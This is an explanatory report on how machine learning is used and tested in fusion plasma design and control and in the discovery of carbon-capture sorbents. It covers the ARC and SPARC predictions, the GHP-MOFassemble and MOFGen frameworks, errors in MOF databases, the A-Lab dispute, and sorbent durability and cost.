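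In *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS’ ARC fusion power plant* (June 2026), CFS announced five peer-reviewed papers on the plant's plasma physics. ARC should produce about 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power and deliver 400 megawatts of electricity to the grid. Its plasma ring would have a major radius of 4.62 metres and carry a current of 12 million amperes in a magnetic field of 11.4 tesla.

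Physicists calculated ARC's fusion power with scaling laws, quasi-linear models and full gyrokinetic simulations. The results range from about 900 to 1,300 megawatts, according to Saltzman, Rodriguez-Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak via plasma composition*. The spread is fairly small for such different methods, but the higher-fidelity models generally predict less power, so the lower half of the range deserves more weight than an average of the models would give it. If the plant turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity, a shortfall of 200 megawatts in fusion power would remove 80 of the 400 megawatts of electricity.

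The agreement makes large mistakes in the core turbulence calculation less likely, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent models would be. The formula in a quasi-linear model is fitted to gyrokinetic simulations, so the two should roughly agree. The physics-based predictions also need a boundary value at the top of the pedestal, a thin layer at the plasma's edge where the pressure rises steeply. A model called EPED supplies this value, and in some of the calculations a neural network replaced EPED, as Hillesheim and Creely reported in a conference abstract, *ARC Physics Basis Progress*. If EPED's pressure is wrong for ARC, every calculation that uses it will be wrong in the same direction. Saltzman and colleagues name the pedestal pressure and the core turbulence as key sources of uncertainty.

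No tokamak has run with ARC's degree of self-heating. *Impact of energetic alpha particles on core turbulence* (2026) puts ARC's Q at about 50 and finds, in simulation, that the fast helium nuclei reduce turbulence. That would improve performance, but the effect is also only a prediction until a machine produces enough of these nuclei.

Saltzman and colleagues also used a machine-learning method, Bayesian optimisation, to propose an operating plan. The method fits a statistical model to the simulations run so far and uses it to choose the next one. It varied the mix of impurities, the pedestal density and the shape of the plasma's cross-section. The best plan it found gives about 30 per cent more fusion power than the standard one, or 65 per cent more if the plasma can also be taller. Part of the gain comes from adding impurities, which dilute the fuel but also suppress turbulence.

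The predicted 30 per cent is smaller than the spread between models of the standard plan, whose highest figure is 44 per cent above the lowest. Some of a model's errors should cancel when the same model is used to compare two plans. But the optimiser favours plans whose power the model overestimates. Predicted power also drops sharply beyond the best level of impurities, so a small error in the model could put the plan past that level.

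Operators could try such a plan gradually, adding impurities from shot to shot and stopping if performance fell, but they couldn't adjust the radius of a finished machine or the position of its coils this way. The taller plasma is a mixed case because it needs stronger equipment to keep it from drifting up or down, which engineers would have to plan for before construction.

### What SPARC can measure

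SPARC could settle several of these questions before ARC's design is final. According to Looby, CFS was still assembling the machine in May 2026 but had begun commissioning many of its systems. SPARC's major radius is 1.85 metres, so it is much smaller than ARC, but its magnetic field is about as strong. Its designers predict a Q of 11, at which helium nuclei would supply about 69 per cent of the plasma's heating.

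Thermocouples and cameras in the divertor would test the shadows HEAT predicts and the width of the exhaust layer. Looby's group has prepared for this with synthetic diagnostics, programs that calculate the signal each sensor should produce. Physicists can then compare predicted and measured signals directly, without first inferring a heat flux. The pressure at the top of the pedestal would test EPED, while core temperatures and the neutron count would test the turbulence models and the fusion power they predict. These measurements need to be separate because a weaker pedestal and milder turbulence than predicted could together give the right fusion power, and the errors might not cancel again in ARC.

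A Q above 5 would be especially informative because the helium nuclei would then supply more than half of the heating. Extrapolating from 69 to 91 per cent is a much shorter step than extrapolating from present experiments, where the nuclei supply very little. However, SPARC will have relatively few sensors, and in later campaigns CFS will restrict it to instruments that can survive ARC's neutrons.

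*Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (2025) points out that ARC's design extrapolates from decades of experiments without self-sustaining plasmas, and raises the question of which control problems SPARC should resolve before ARC's design is final. CFS plans to build ARC in the early 2030s. If it orders major components before SPARC reaches high performance, SPARC's measurements will arrive too late to change those components.

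### Controllers tested on real tokamaks

Unlike ARC's predictions, machine-learning controllers have been physically tested. In 2022 Google DeepMind and Swiss physicists published *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a network in a simulator to adjust the voltages of the magnet coils, then used it to control plasmas in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. If the simulator had been badly wrong, the plasma would have drifted or collapsed within a fraction of a second.

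At the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, a Princeton-led team trained a model on past experiments to forecast tearing instabilities, which break up the magnetic surfaces. The model could give up to 300 milliseconds' warning, enough time for a controller to avoid the instabilities by changing the operating conditions, according to a university account quoted in Slashdot's *Engineers Use AI To Wrangle Fusion Power For the Grid*. A related project adjusts small magnetic perturbations during the shot. Operators previously had to fix these settings in advance because conventional calculations take tens of seconds for a single moment, according to Princeton Engineering.

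The closest parallel to HEAT-ML is DivControlNN, a surrogate used on the South Korean tokamak KSTAR and described in *Detachment control in KSTAR with Tungsten divertor* (2025). It was trained on two-dimensional simulations of the exhaust and estimates the heat reaching the divertor from a few live measurements. A controller uses the estimate to keep the plasma detached, meaning that the exhaust cools before it touches the tiles. The prototype controlled detachment on the real machine despite limited training data and inputs.

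A controller has an easier task than a design model in one respect, because it receives new measurements many times a second and can correct for a model that is somewhat wrong. A failed test on a present-day machine also usually ruins only one shot. But success on DIII-D or KSTAR only supports using the controller on that machine under similar conditions, and SPARC has no past shots to train on. The KSTAR researchers also see such surrogates as a way to control future reactors with few sensors, where operators would rely more on the surrogate's estimates and have fewer measurements to check them against.

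## AI-generated sorbents: can the proposed crystals be made?

Chemists can test a new sorbent with less than a gram of powder, but a generative model produces only atomic coordinates, so they must first synthesize the material. Two well-documented projects have together generated almost 380,000 metal-organic frameworks. Chemists made five materials based on these proposals but did not measure the carbon dioxide uptake of any of them.

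### From coordinates to a crystal

Researchers put generated frameworks through a series of filters, usually starting with the cheapest. The first is valid chemistry. No two atoms may be closer together than real bonds allow, each atom needs a plausible number of neighbours, and the electric charges must add up to zero. In MOF-5, a well-known zinc framework, the repeating unit has four zinc ions with a charge of +2 each, one oxygen ion with −2, and three linkers with −2 each:

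4 × 2 − 2 − 3 × 2 = 0.

A framework with valid chemistry may still not hold its shape. Researchers check this by relaxing the structure on a computer, which means moving the atoms until the forces on them are nearly zero. They can also run a molecular dynamics simulation, which tracks how the atoms move at room temperature.

Chemists usually predict uptake with a method called grand canonical Monte Carlo. A program randomly tries to insert, move or remove gas molecules in the pores. It accepts or rejects each attempt according to the energy change, the temperature and the gas pressure. After many attempts, the number of molecules in the pores settles around an average, which is the predicted uptake.

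The likelihood that a crystal can be made is harder to calculate. The usual scores estimate how difficult the linker molecule is to make, but they don't predict whether the linker and metal will assemble into the intended crystal. Chemists have to test that in the laboratory. They heat a metal salt and the linker in a solvent, try many concentrations and temperatures, and use X-rays to examine any solid that forms.

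Regularly spaced layers of atoms reflect X-rays strongly at particular angles, so each crystal structure has its own pattern of peaks. If a single crystal is large enough, a crystallographer can usually work out where its atoms are. In a powder, many of the reflections overlap, so chemists mostly compare the powder's pattern with the one a proposed structure should produce.

### Six candidates from 120,000 frameworks

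*A generative artificial intelligence framework based on a molecular diffusion model* (Park, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes GHP-MOFassemble, a project led from Argonne National Laboratory. The researchers began with hMOF, a library of about 138,000 hypothetical frameworks with simulated uptakes. They cut the linkers of its best performers into 540 fragments, and a diffusion model joined the fragments with new atoms to make 64,800 linkers. Of these, 12,305 remained after the researchers added hydrogen atoms, checked for points where a linker could attach to metal, and excluded those containing any of three elements that hMOF lacks.

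A program then combined randomly chosen linkers with one of three common metal nodes, always in the same cubic arrangement, to make 120,000 frameworks. In 78,796 of them, no atoms were too close together. Of those, only 18,770 had bonds that a standard force field (a set of formulas for the forces between atoms) could describe. Three neural networks trained on hMOF predicted high uptake for 364 of these, and 102 of the 364 kept their shape in molecular dynamics simulations. In Monte Carlo simulations, six of the 102 exceeded the target of 2 millimoles (88 milligrams) of carbon dioxide per gram at 0.1 bar.

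The networks had selected all 102 frameworks for high uptake, but the simulation confirmed it in only 6 per cent of them. In hMOF, 4.8 per cent of the frameworks with the same nodes and arrangement exceed the target, so the shortlist was hardly better than a random draw from the library. One reason is that the researchers deliberately made the selection lenient by adding the spread of the three networks' predictions to the average before comparing the total with the target. This keeps uncertain candidates, but it also favours frameworks for which the predictions differ widely. High uptake may also be rarer among generated frameworks than in hMOF, but this is unknown because the researchers simulated only the shortlist.

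The stability test covered 200 trillionths of a second. The force field treats bonds as springs that can stretch but not break, so a framework that would decompose in reality could still pass. The uptake simulation included only carbon dioxide, but real exhaust also contains nitrogen and water vapour.

Park and colleagues also scored how hard the linkers would be to make. They found no extreme scores and removed no linkers on that basis. But most of the 364 candidates consist of three or four frameworks grown through one another, and chemists often can't control how many will interlock. The project ended with the simulations, so nobody tried to grow the six crystals.

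### Five materials from MOFGen

MOFGen reached the laboratory stage. *System of Agentic AI for the Discovery of Metal-Organic Frameworks* (Jaffrelot Inizan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, a collaboration between Google DeepMind, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley. A language model proposes chemical formulas, and a diffusion model arranges the atoms. The main run generated 259,559 zinc frameworks.

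The researchers successfully relaxed 251,118 of these with a learned force field, and 72 per cent of those still had large enough pores afterwards. They then ran a large sample of the linkers through commercial software, which rated about 94 per cent as possible to make, some of them with difficulty. In a blind survey, five chemists agreed with most of the software's rejections but with only 40 per cent of its approvals. Nobody tried to make the surveyed linkers, so the chemists' judgement is also a prediction, but it suggests that the software approved too many. Stricter rules reduced the list to 349 linkers.

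| Stage | GHP-MOFassemble | MOFGen |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks generated | 120,000 | 259,559 |
| Valid chemistry and geometry | 18,770 | About 181,000 |
| Stable structure | 102 of the 364 chosen for uptake | About 3,000 relaxed with DFT |
| Uptake above target in simulation | 6 | Not used as a filter |
| Likely synthesis | Linkers scored, none removed | 349 linkers |
| Made in the laboratory | 0 | 5 |
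| X-ray pattern matches a proposed structure | – | 4 |
| Carbon dioxide uptake measured | 0 | 0 |

The five materials contain only three different linkers, and the researchers bought all three from chemical suppliers. One, muconate, had already appeared in an aluminium framework. Another is based on perylene, a compound of fused carbon rings, and chemists substituted it for a similar generated linker that was hard to make. The third, dimethylfumarate, which the model had often proposed, is in three of the five materials.

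These results are weak evidence about the quality of the final list. According to the paper's supplement, the strict rules required linkers that contain an aromatic ring and had not been reported in a framework before, but muconate and dimethylfumarate have no aromatic ring. Jaffrelot Inizan and colleagues also don't report how many syntheses failed, so 5 out of 349 is not a success rate.

The X-ray evidence is uneven. For AI-MOF-4, the researchers determined the structure from a single crystal. They found solvent molecules attached to the zinc, which had distorted the expected cubic shape. AI-MOF-1, 2 and 3 have powder patterns that match simulated ones. AI-MOF-5, an aluminium compound, has a main peak at 7.5 degrees. By Bragg's law, which relates the angle of a peak to the distance between layers of atoms, that distance is

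1.54 / (2 × sin 3.75°) ≈ 11.8 ångströms,

where 1.54 ångströms is the X-ray wavelength and an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. Such a wide spacing is consistent with a porous framework, but many frameworks could produce it. The researchers couldn't simulate a structure for this material, although they conclude that all five agree with the generated ones.

They also recorded the patterns of at least four materials while the samples were still wet with solvent. A chemist has to empty a framework's pores before using it as a sorbent, and some frameworks collapse in the process. A machine-learning model predicted that MOFGen's frameworks would survive this better on average than known ones, but the researchers report no experiment testing this. They also didn't measure gas uptake. The five materials therefore show that chemists can make some of what MOFGen proposes, or something close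 to it, but not that any of it captures carbon dioxide.

An older project shows that the full sequence can work. In 2019, Boyd and colleagues used conventional software to assemble more than 325,000 hypothetical frameworks and searched them for a particular arrangement of atoms that binds carbon dioxide. They made two of the frameworks, and both performed as simulated, according to *Hunting Structural Demons in Digital Reticular Chemistry* (Chung and Lah, 2026), a review of errors in framework databases.

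### Errors in "computation-ready" databases

Generative models and surrogates learn from databases in which many entries are chemically impossible. A simulation needs every atom in a definite place, but the experimental entries come from crystallographers' files, which often leave out hydrogen atoms because they scatter X-rays weakly. The files may also list two alternative positions for one atom or omit the disordered contents of the pores.

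The CoRE MOF database, which began in 2014, uses automated programs to convert these files into "computation-ready" structures by removing solvent and trying to fill the gaps. The label means that a simulation will run on the structure, even if no such material could exist.

In one entry, two water molecules attached to yttrium were missing all four of their hydrogen atoms. Without its hydrogens, each water molecule looks like an oxide ion with a charge of −2. To balance the two ions, yttrium's charge would have to rise by four, from its real value of +3 to +7. That is impossible, since an yttrium atom has only three electrons it can readily lose.

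In another entry, the software removed positive ions from the pores along with the solvent, which made zinc appear to have a charge of +3 instead of +2. Chung and Lah also describe a nickel framework whose charge might be balanced either by hydrogen on the linkers or by unseen ions in the pores. Neither the file nor the original paper contains enough information to determine which.

White and colleagues (2025) wrote a program, MOSAEC, that checks for such errors by calculating the oxidation state of each metal atom, the charge it would have if its bonds were fully ionic. Its results matched manual inspection for 96 per cent of 14,796 structures. They then ran it on 14 databases containing more than 1.9 million structures. Chung and Lah report that the error rate exceeded 40 per cent in most of these databases. It was 40 per cent in the library behind hMOF, on which GHP-MOFassemble's networks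 were trained, and 21 per cent in Boyd's library, which was part of MOFGen's training data.

Other programs check for different faults and report different error rates. Chen and Manz flagged about 25 per cent of the 2019 version of CoRE MOF for problems such as overlapping atoms and missing hydrogens. Jin, Jablonka and colleagues (2025) developed *MOFChecker*, which detects errors and repairs some of them, and found significant errors in 38 per cent of the 2014 version.

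White and colleagues also examined the top candidates from eight screening studies and found that 52 per cent were invalid. The optimiser's curse may have contributed, since some errors raise a framework's predicted uptake, but the underlying databases already had high error rates.

For the 2025 version of CoRE MOF, the developers changed how the software separates solvent from the framework. The older software used a fixed distance to decide which atoms were bonded to the framework, so it sometimes deleted loosely attached metal atoms as if they were solvent. The new software increases the distance until the framework includes every metal atom. The developers also stopped forcing every entry into a complete structure, and instead classify 17,202 entries as computation-ready and 23,635 as not ready.

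Such caution also excludes good structures. MOFClassifier, a neural network that the developers later added as another check, classified about 12 per cent of the entries without a "ready" label as valid. These included Cu-BTC, a well-known framework that rule-based checks had rejected because its metal atoms have unusual surroundings.

These repairs do not automatically correct models already trained on older data. Chung and Lah warn that generative models may learn impossible oxidation states from this data and reproduce them in new databases. Few researchers have measured how often this happens.

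### How one wrong charge changes the predicted uptake

Each positive ion that the software removed from the zinc framework carried a charge of +1. Programs that assign charges to atoms normally make the total zero, so they would spread the missing charge over the rest of the framework. If one zinc atom received a fifth of it, that atom would be 0.2 units too positive.

A standard simulation model of carbon dioxide gives the carbon atom a charge of +0.70 and each oxygen −0.35, with the oxygens 1.16 ångströms from the carbon. If the molecule points at the zinc with its carbon 4 ångströms away, the oxygens are 2.84 and 5.16 ångströms away. By Coulomb's law, the extra charge changes the molecule's energy by

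14.4 × 0.2 × (0.70/4 − 0.35/2.84 − 0.35/5.16) ≈ −0.046 electronvolts,

where 14.4 is the electrostatic constant in these units. The attraction wins because one of the negative oxygens is closest to the zinc.

At low pressure, the number of molecules at a binding site depends exponentially on the energy divided by kT, a measure of thermal energy that is about 0.026 electronvolts at room temperature. The small change in energy therefore multiplies the uptake by

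exp(0.046 / 0.026) ≈ 6.

At higher pressure the effect is smaller, because the sites fill up. Suppose carbon dioxide really occupies one site in ten at 0.1 bar, or one full site for every nine empty ones. The error changes this ratio to six for every nine, so 40 per cent of the sites appear full. If the framework has room for 5 millimoles per gram, its predicted uptake rises from 0.5 millimoles per gram, a poor result, to 2, the target used for GHP-MOFassemble.

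This calculation leaves out the other four-fifths of the missing charge, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. Removing the ions also leaves space in the simulated pores that gas could not enter in the real crystal. Such errors can raise or lower the prediction.

### Force fields trained on quantum calculations

Even when the structure is correct, a simulation still needs an accurate formula for the energy. Density functional theory (DFT) is usually more accurate than classical force fields but far too slow for the millions of steps in a Monte Carlo simulation. Researchers therefore train a machine-learned force field to approximate DFT, using energies and forces that DFT has already calculated for many arrangements of atoms.

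The Open DAC project supplies such data for direct air capture, the removal of carbon dioxide from ordinary air. *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* (Sriram, Choi and Yu, 2023) describes its first dataset, which contains more than 38 million DFT calculations on over 8,400 frameworks holding carbon dioxide, water or both. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (Sriram, Kitchin and colleagues, 2025) describes an expanded version with nearly 60 million calculations on about 15,000 frameworks, which adds nitrogen and oxygen.

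The newer dataset also includes gas molecules in unfavourable positions. A simulation that inserts molecules at random will often put them too close to a pore wall, where a force field trained only on favourable positions may wrongly predict an attraction.

Sriram and colleagues report that the 2025 calculations are more accurate than earlier ones and account better for the frameworks' flexibility. Models trained on the 2023 data may therefore have inherited errors that the 2025 data correct.

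Developers usually report a force field's error in electronvolts, and an error that looks small in those units can have a large effect on predicted uptake. An error of 0.05 electronvolts in the binding energy changes the predicted uptake at low pressure by a factor of about 7, and an error of 0.1 by a factor of nearly 50. Carbon dioxide in air has a pressure of only about 0.0004 bar, low enough that the full factor often applies. Errors usually vary with the metal and the linker, so they can also change how the frameworks rank.

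DFT also has errors. Carbon dioxide often sticks to a pore partly through dispersion, a weak attraction between neighbouring molecules that arises from the movement of their electrons. Common versions of DFT describe dispersion poorly, so researchers add a correction, as the MOFGen team did. Different versions and corrections can give different binding energies, and so can force fields trained on their results.

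Many uptake simulations also hold the framework rigid, although real frameworks can bend when gas enters. *Comparing classical and machine learning force fields for modeling deformation* (2025) examines this bending for 59 combinations of framework and gas molecule. The researchers treated a deformation as negligible if it required no more than 0.05 electronvolts per repeating unit of the crystal. However, if a single gas molecule accounts for all of that energy, ignoring it could change the predicted uptake at low pressure by the same factor of 7.

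The researchers had chosen the combinations using energies from the 2023 dataset. Their own DFT calculations used somewhat different settings, and the frameworks no longer split evenly between negligible and significant deformation. They excluded one further case because its pores collapsed when DFT relaxed the structure, which a rigid simulation would have missed.

In 15 of the 59 combinations, the framework bound the gas strongly enough for the researchers to call it chemisorption, in which the molecule typically forms a chemical bond with the framework. Classical force fields with fixed bonds cannot describe such a reaction, so learned ones could be especially useful if their training data include enough examples of it.

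### The A-Lab dispute over automated confirmation

Automated X-ray analysis can also go wrong after a material has been made. The best-known dispute about this concerns inorganic powders, mostly oxides and phosphates, that were not intended as sorbents. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley where machine-learning models proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and software analysed the products' X-ray patterns. In the version first published, Szymanski and colleagues claimed that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

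The software identified which compounds were likely to be in each powder. It then confirmed them with automated Rietveld refinement, in which a program adjusts the details of a proposed structure until its calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one as closely as possible.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues, chemists at Princeton and University College London, reanalysed the data for these 41 products and two more that the Berkeley team had made by hand. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), they concluded that none of the 43 was new. Some targets fitted the measured pattern very poorly. In other cases, known compounds or mixtures of them explained the pattern better than the target did.

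About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with disordered atoms. In a mixed crystal of sodium chloride and potassium chloride, for example, sodium and potassium atoms are distributed at random over the same set of positions. Standard DFT calculations require a whole atom in each position, so databases of predictions list ordered versions and may treat them as new compounds. Ordering often adds peaks to the X-ray pattern or changes the heights of existing ones. But if the two elements have similar numbers of electrons, the X-ray pattern may not distinguish the ordered version from the disordered one.

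Leeman and colleagues argue that the analysis tested for the target material but did not properly test for alternatives. A chemist who claims a new material should also check whether leftover ingredients or known compounds could explain the pattern, and should measure which elements the sample contains.

The Berkeley team replied in an *Author Correction* (2026). Their manual re-analysis of the patterns, which reviewers checked, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left the other four inconclusive. They excluded one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also explained that "novel" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

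The corrected article reports success for 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent. In all 36 cases, the team could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. This test partly answers the critics because it compares explanations with and without the target. But the team counts a disordered version of a target as a success, and many of the samples contain prominent by-products. The A-Lab may therefore have made most of its targets in this broader sense without discovering any new materials.

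The failed targets also show the limits of the earlier stability filter. Szymanski and colleagues found no clear relationship between a target's calculated stability and whether the A-Lab could make it. They traced three failures to problems with DFT. For one target, every attempt produced a well-known compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen that DFT had wrongly predicted to be highly unstable.

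An automated laboratory for sorbents could make the same mistake, because one metal and one linker can often form several different frameworks. If its software compares the X-ray pattern only with the intended structure, it may accept the wrong framework. Measuring how much nitrogen the powder takes up once its pores are emptied would be a separate check, since the amount should match the pore volume of the intended structure.

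## From a sorbent sample to a working capture plant

A chemist can make the intended framework and still measure less carbon dioxide uptake than its ideal structure should allow, because something else occupies the pores. Water did this in COF-999-NH2, a covalent organic framework (COF). COFs are porous crystals like MOFs, but they have strong bonds between light atoms such as carbon and nitrogen instead of metal nodes. People designed COF-999-NH2, but an AI-generated framework could have the same problem.

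### Residual water in COF-999-NH2

Chemists at the University of California, Berkeley, make COF-999, a sorbent for capturing carbon dioxide from air, from an intermediate called COF-999-NH2. They flush the intermediate with amines, which attach to its NH2 groups and grow into short chains inside the pores.

Daglar, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Stacking Heterogeneity, Layer Buckling, and Residual Water in COF-999-NH2*, combined DFT, molecular dynamics and Monte Carlo simulations with experiments and found that the intermediate differs from an idealised model with flat, neatly stacked layers and empty pores. Shifting the layers sideways hardly changes their energy, so the crystal contains a mixture of stackings. The layers also buckle, and water stays in the pores. The simulations predicted this water before experiments confirmed it, which is better evidence than an explanation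 fitted to an existing measurement.

The water lowers uptake because it starts unwanted polymerisation. The amine chains are meant to grow from the NH2 groups, and chains that start at a water molecule presumably are not anchored to the pore wall. Daglar and colleagues derive the design rule that pores should be water-repellent so that no water remains. This rule needs its own test because water-repellent groups take up space that amines could use.

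A mismatch between simulated and measured uptake can come from the force field, even when residual water seems a likely cause. *Molecular Simulation of a Zn-Triazamacrocyle Metal-Organic Frameworks Family with Extraframework Anions* (2019) describes such a mismatch in a zinc framework. The researchers suspected traces of water, so they added 16 water molecules to each repeating unit of the simulated crystal, the most they thought could remain. The crystal then held too little carbon dioxide to fit the measurements. They next adjusted the force field, and the simulation matched better when they removed the electrostatic attraction between the framework and the gas. They concluded that charges from quantum calculations do not always work with a gas model that other researchers had fitted to bulk fluids.

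### What screening leaves out

Most screening simulations calculate how much carbon dioxide a perfect, dry crystal holds once uptake has stopped. A plant also depends on properties that must be measured in separate tests.

| Property | How it can spoil a good prediction | Test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity | Water occupies binding sites or attacks the framework | Breakthrough test in humid gas; soaking in water, then X-ray diffraction |
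| Oxygen | It slowly breaks down amines | Repeated cycles with and without oxygen |
| Trace gases | Sulphur dioxide binds permanently | Repeated cycles in gas with a realistic dose of it |
| Heat of regeneration | Releasing the gas takes too much energy | Calorimetry, then metering the heat over whole cycles |
| Speed of uptake | The plant needs much more sorbent | Breakthrough test at the plant's gas speed |
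| Pellet strength | Dust blocks the flow, or the binder reacts with the sorbent | Crushing and tumbling tests; cycling the finished pellets |
| Degradation | Capacity falls over months | Hundreds or thousands of full cycles |
| Cost | A good sorbent is too expensive to replace | A cost model that uses the measured values above |

In a breakthrough test, gas of known composition flows through a tube of sorbent while an analyser measures what comes out. At first almost no carbon dioxide leaves the tube. As the sorbent fills up, the outlet concentration rises to match the inlet. The uptake is the amount of carbon dioxide that went in minus the amount that came out. A gradual rise in the outlet concentration is often a sign that the sorbent takes up carbon dioxide slowly.

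Weighing the sample is simpler, but the weight alone doesn't show how much of the gain is water and how much is carbon dioxide. *Cooperative lattice theory for CO2 adsorption in diamine-appended metal organic framework* (2024) describes a sample that took up mostly water in humid gas, and its weight gain levelled off at 15.3 millimoles per gram, or about 275 milligrams. The researchers then switched to dry gas and assumed that the weight lost was water and the weight kept was carbon dioxide. If a tenth of the water had stayed in the sample, they would have counted it as an extra 0.6 millimoles of carbon dioxide per gram, so they also ran breakthrough tests.

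So much water also costs energy. Evaporating a mole of it takes about 44 kilojoules. If a sorbent held 15.3 millimoles of water and 2 millimoles (88 milligrams) of carbon dioxide per gram, and the operator drove off both in every cycle, the water alone would require

(15.3 × 44) / 88 ≈ 7.7 gigajoules per tonne of carbon dioxide.

For comparison, Liu (2026) reports a total of 4.1 gigajoules per tonne for an electrochemical system that is not very sensitive to humidity.

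Water can increase the amount of carbon dioxide a sorbent takes up. The review *Advanced Porous Materials for Maritime Carbon Capture* cites COF-609, an amine-bearing framework that takes up 29 per cent more carbon dioxide at 50 per cent relative humidity than in dry conditions. A screening study limited to dry gas would underrate it. Stability in water has to be checked separately. *Amine‐Functionalized Triazolate‐Based Metal–Organic Frameworks for Enhanced Diluted CO2 Capture Performance* reports that the X-ray pattern of a framework called NICS-24 was intact after three days in water at 60 degrees.

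Cycling tests can also identify what damages a sorbent. *Performance Degradation of Amine-Infused Fiber Sorbents for Direct Air Capture* reports that fibres made of silica, an amine polymer and cellulose acetate lost performance even when cycled in gas without oxygen, which ruled out oxidation as the cause. Spectra showed that the amine was reacting with the cellulose acetate, the plastic that gives the fibre its shape. A test of only the amine and silica, as a loose powder, would have missed this reaction.

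Trace gases can quickly damage a sorbent. *Combined Superbase Ionic Liquid Approach to Separate CO2 from Flue Gas* describes a capture liquid that is deactivated when sulphur dioxide binds to it irreversibly. The researchers placed a second liquid upstream to catch the sulphur dioxide and ran 30 cycles in gas with 14 per cent carbon dioxide and 0.2 per cent sulphur dioxide. Even with this protection, the capacity fell from 0.77 to 0.71 molecules of carbon dioxide per unit of liquid after one cycle, a drop slightly larger than the measurement error of 0.04.

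Simulations of uptake at equilibrium don't show how fast a sorbent fills. *Abnormal CO2 and H2O Diffusion in CALF-20(Zn) Metal-Organic Framework Angstropores* (Magnin, 2023) notes that researchers have studied how fast gas moves in MOFs much less than how much they hold. COF-999 takes about 18 minutes to fill halfway in humid air and about two hours to fill completely, according to SciTechDaily's *Berkeley's Magic Material* (2024). If releasing the gas takes another 30 minutes, an operator who stops at half capacity completes a cycle in 48 minutes instead of 150 and captures about 56 per cent more carbon dioxide per day. But each tonne then takes twice as many cycles, which adds heating and wear.

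The gas must also pass through the sorbent easily. About 1.4 million cubic metres of air contain a tonne of carbon dioxide, so a plant that catches 80 per cent of it, as Liu's device does, must move 1.7 million cubic metres for each tonne it captures. Liu's device has a pressure drop below 150 pascals, so even a perfect fan would need up to 0.26 gigajoules per tonne. A bed of fine pellets with ten times the pressure drop would need 2.6 gigajoules. Liu also reports that the device kept more than 90 per cent of its capacity after over 1,000 hours of operation. Few studies measure so many of these properties together, but the device was only 20 square centimetres in area, and 1,000 hours is six weeks. If it lost 10 per cent of its remaining capacity every 1,000 hours, it would have about 40 per cent left after a year of continuous operation.

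### How many cycles are enough?

COF-999 survived 100 cycles without losing capacity. Omar Yaghi, whose Berkeley group made it, called it "the best material out there for direct air capture". His start-up, Atoco, helped pay for the work. According to SciTechDaily, 200 grams could capture 20 kilograms of carbon dioxide a year. At 88 milligrams of carbon dioxide per gram of sorbent, that would take about 1,140 full cycles a year, so the test covered roughly one month of use. An earlier sorbent from the same laboratory, an amine-bearing version of MOF-808, broke down only after hundreds of cycles, so a 100-cycle test might have missed the problem.

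Researchers can shorten durability testing with accelerated ageing, running the sorbent hotter or with more oxygen than a plant would and hoping to cause years of damage in weeks. This works only if the harsher conditions cause the same reactions as normal use, and researchers have not yet agreed on a standard procedure, according to *Understanding and mitigating degradation in amine-based sorbents for CO2 direct air capture*.

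A sorbent's capacity when fresh can overstate how much it will capture after repeated use, as a fluid from the University of Helsinki shows. Chemists there found it by testing different bases for more than a year, without a generative model. According to the university's *Efficient method to capture carbon dioxide from the atmosphere*, one gram takes up 156 milligrams of carbon dioxide from untreated air and releases it within 30 minutes at 70 degrees. The fluid retains 75 per cent of its capacity after 50 cycles and 50 per cent after 100.

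If capacity falls in a straight line between these points, it averages 87.5 per cent over the first 50 cycles and 62.5 per cent over the next 50. One kilogram of fluid then captures

0.156 × (50 × 0.875 + 50 × 0.625) = 11.7 kilograms

over 100 cycles, compared with 15.6 kilograms if it lost nothing. The published paper has slightly lower figures. Eshaghi Gorji, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Air Capture*, give 154 milligrams and 74 per cent after 50 cycles, which makes about 11.5 kilograms instead of 15.4.

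The fluid initially holds nearly twice as much carbon dioxide as COF-999, but by the hundredth cycle it holds only 78 milligrams per gram, less than COF-999's 88. As its capacity falls, the operator has to heat more fluid to release each tonne of carbon dioxide. With a typical heat capacity of 2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, warming the fluid from 25 to 70 degrees takes about 0.6 gigajoules per tonne of carbon dioxide at first and 1.2 after 100 cycles. Breaking the bond between the fluid and the carbon dioxide takes further heat.

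Replacing the fluid adds a larger cost. An operator who discarded it after 100 cycles would use about 85 kilograms per tonne of carbon dioxide captured. Even at an illustrative price of 5 dollars a kilogram, the fluid would cost about 430 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide.

Running the fluid longer would spread its cost over more captured CO2, but how long it can run depends on how its capacity declines. If the decline stayed linear, the fluid would have no capacity left after 200 cycles, having captured 15.6 kilograms of CO2 per kilogram of fluid. If it instead lost half its remaining capacity every 100 cycles, the total would approach 22.5 kilograms. Over the 100 measured cycles, the totals for the two cases differ by only 4 per cent. Jones and Realff (2024) built a cost model for air capture that includes the rate and form of this loss, because earlier models treated degradation as a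 simple replacement rate.

So far the Helsinki chemists have worked with grams of the fluid. For pilot tests they want to make a solid version by binding it to a material such as silica or graphene oxide. If that material made up half the weight, the capacity per gram would halve, even if all the fluid still captured CO2.

### Field trials of AI-designed sorbents

Developers of air-capture machines usually test a new sorbent in the laboratory, then in a pilot machine, before using it in a plant. Octavia, a company that follows this sequence, describes it in Decarbonisation Technology (2026). No one appears to have published independent measurements from pilot machines or plants for any sorbent designed with AI.

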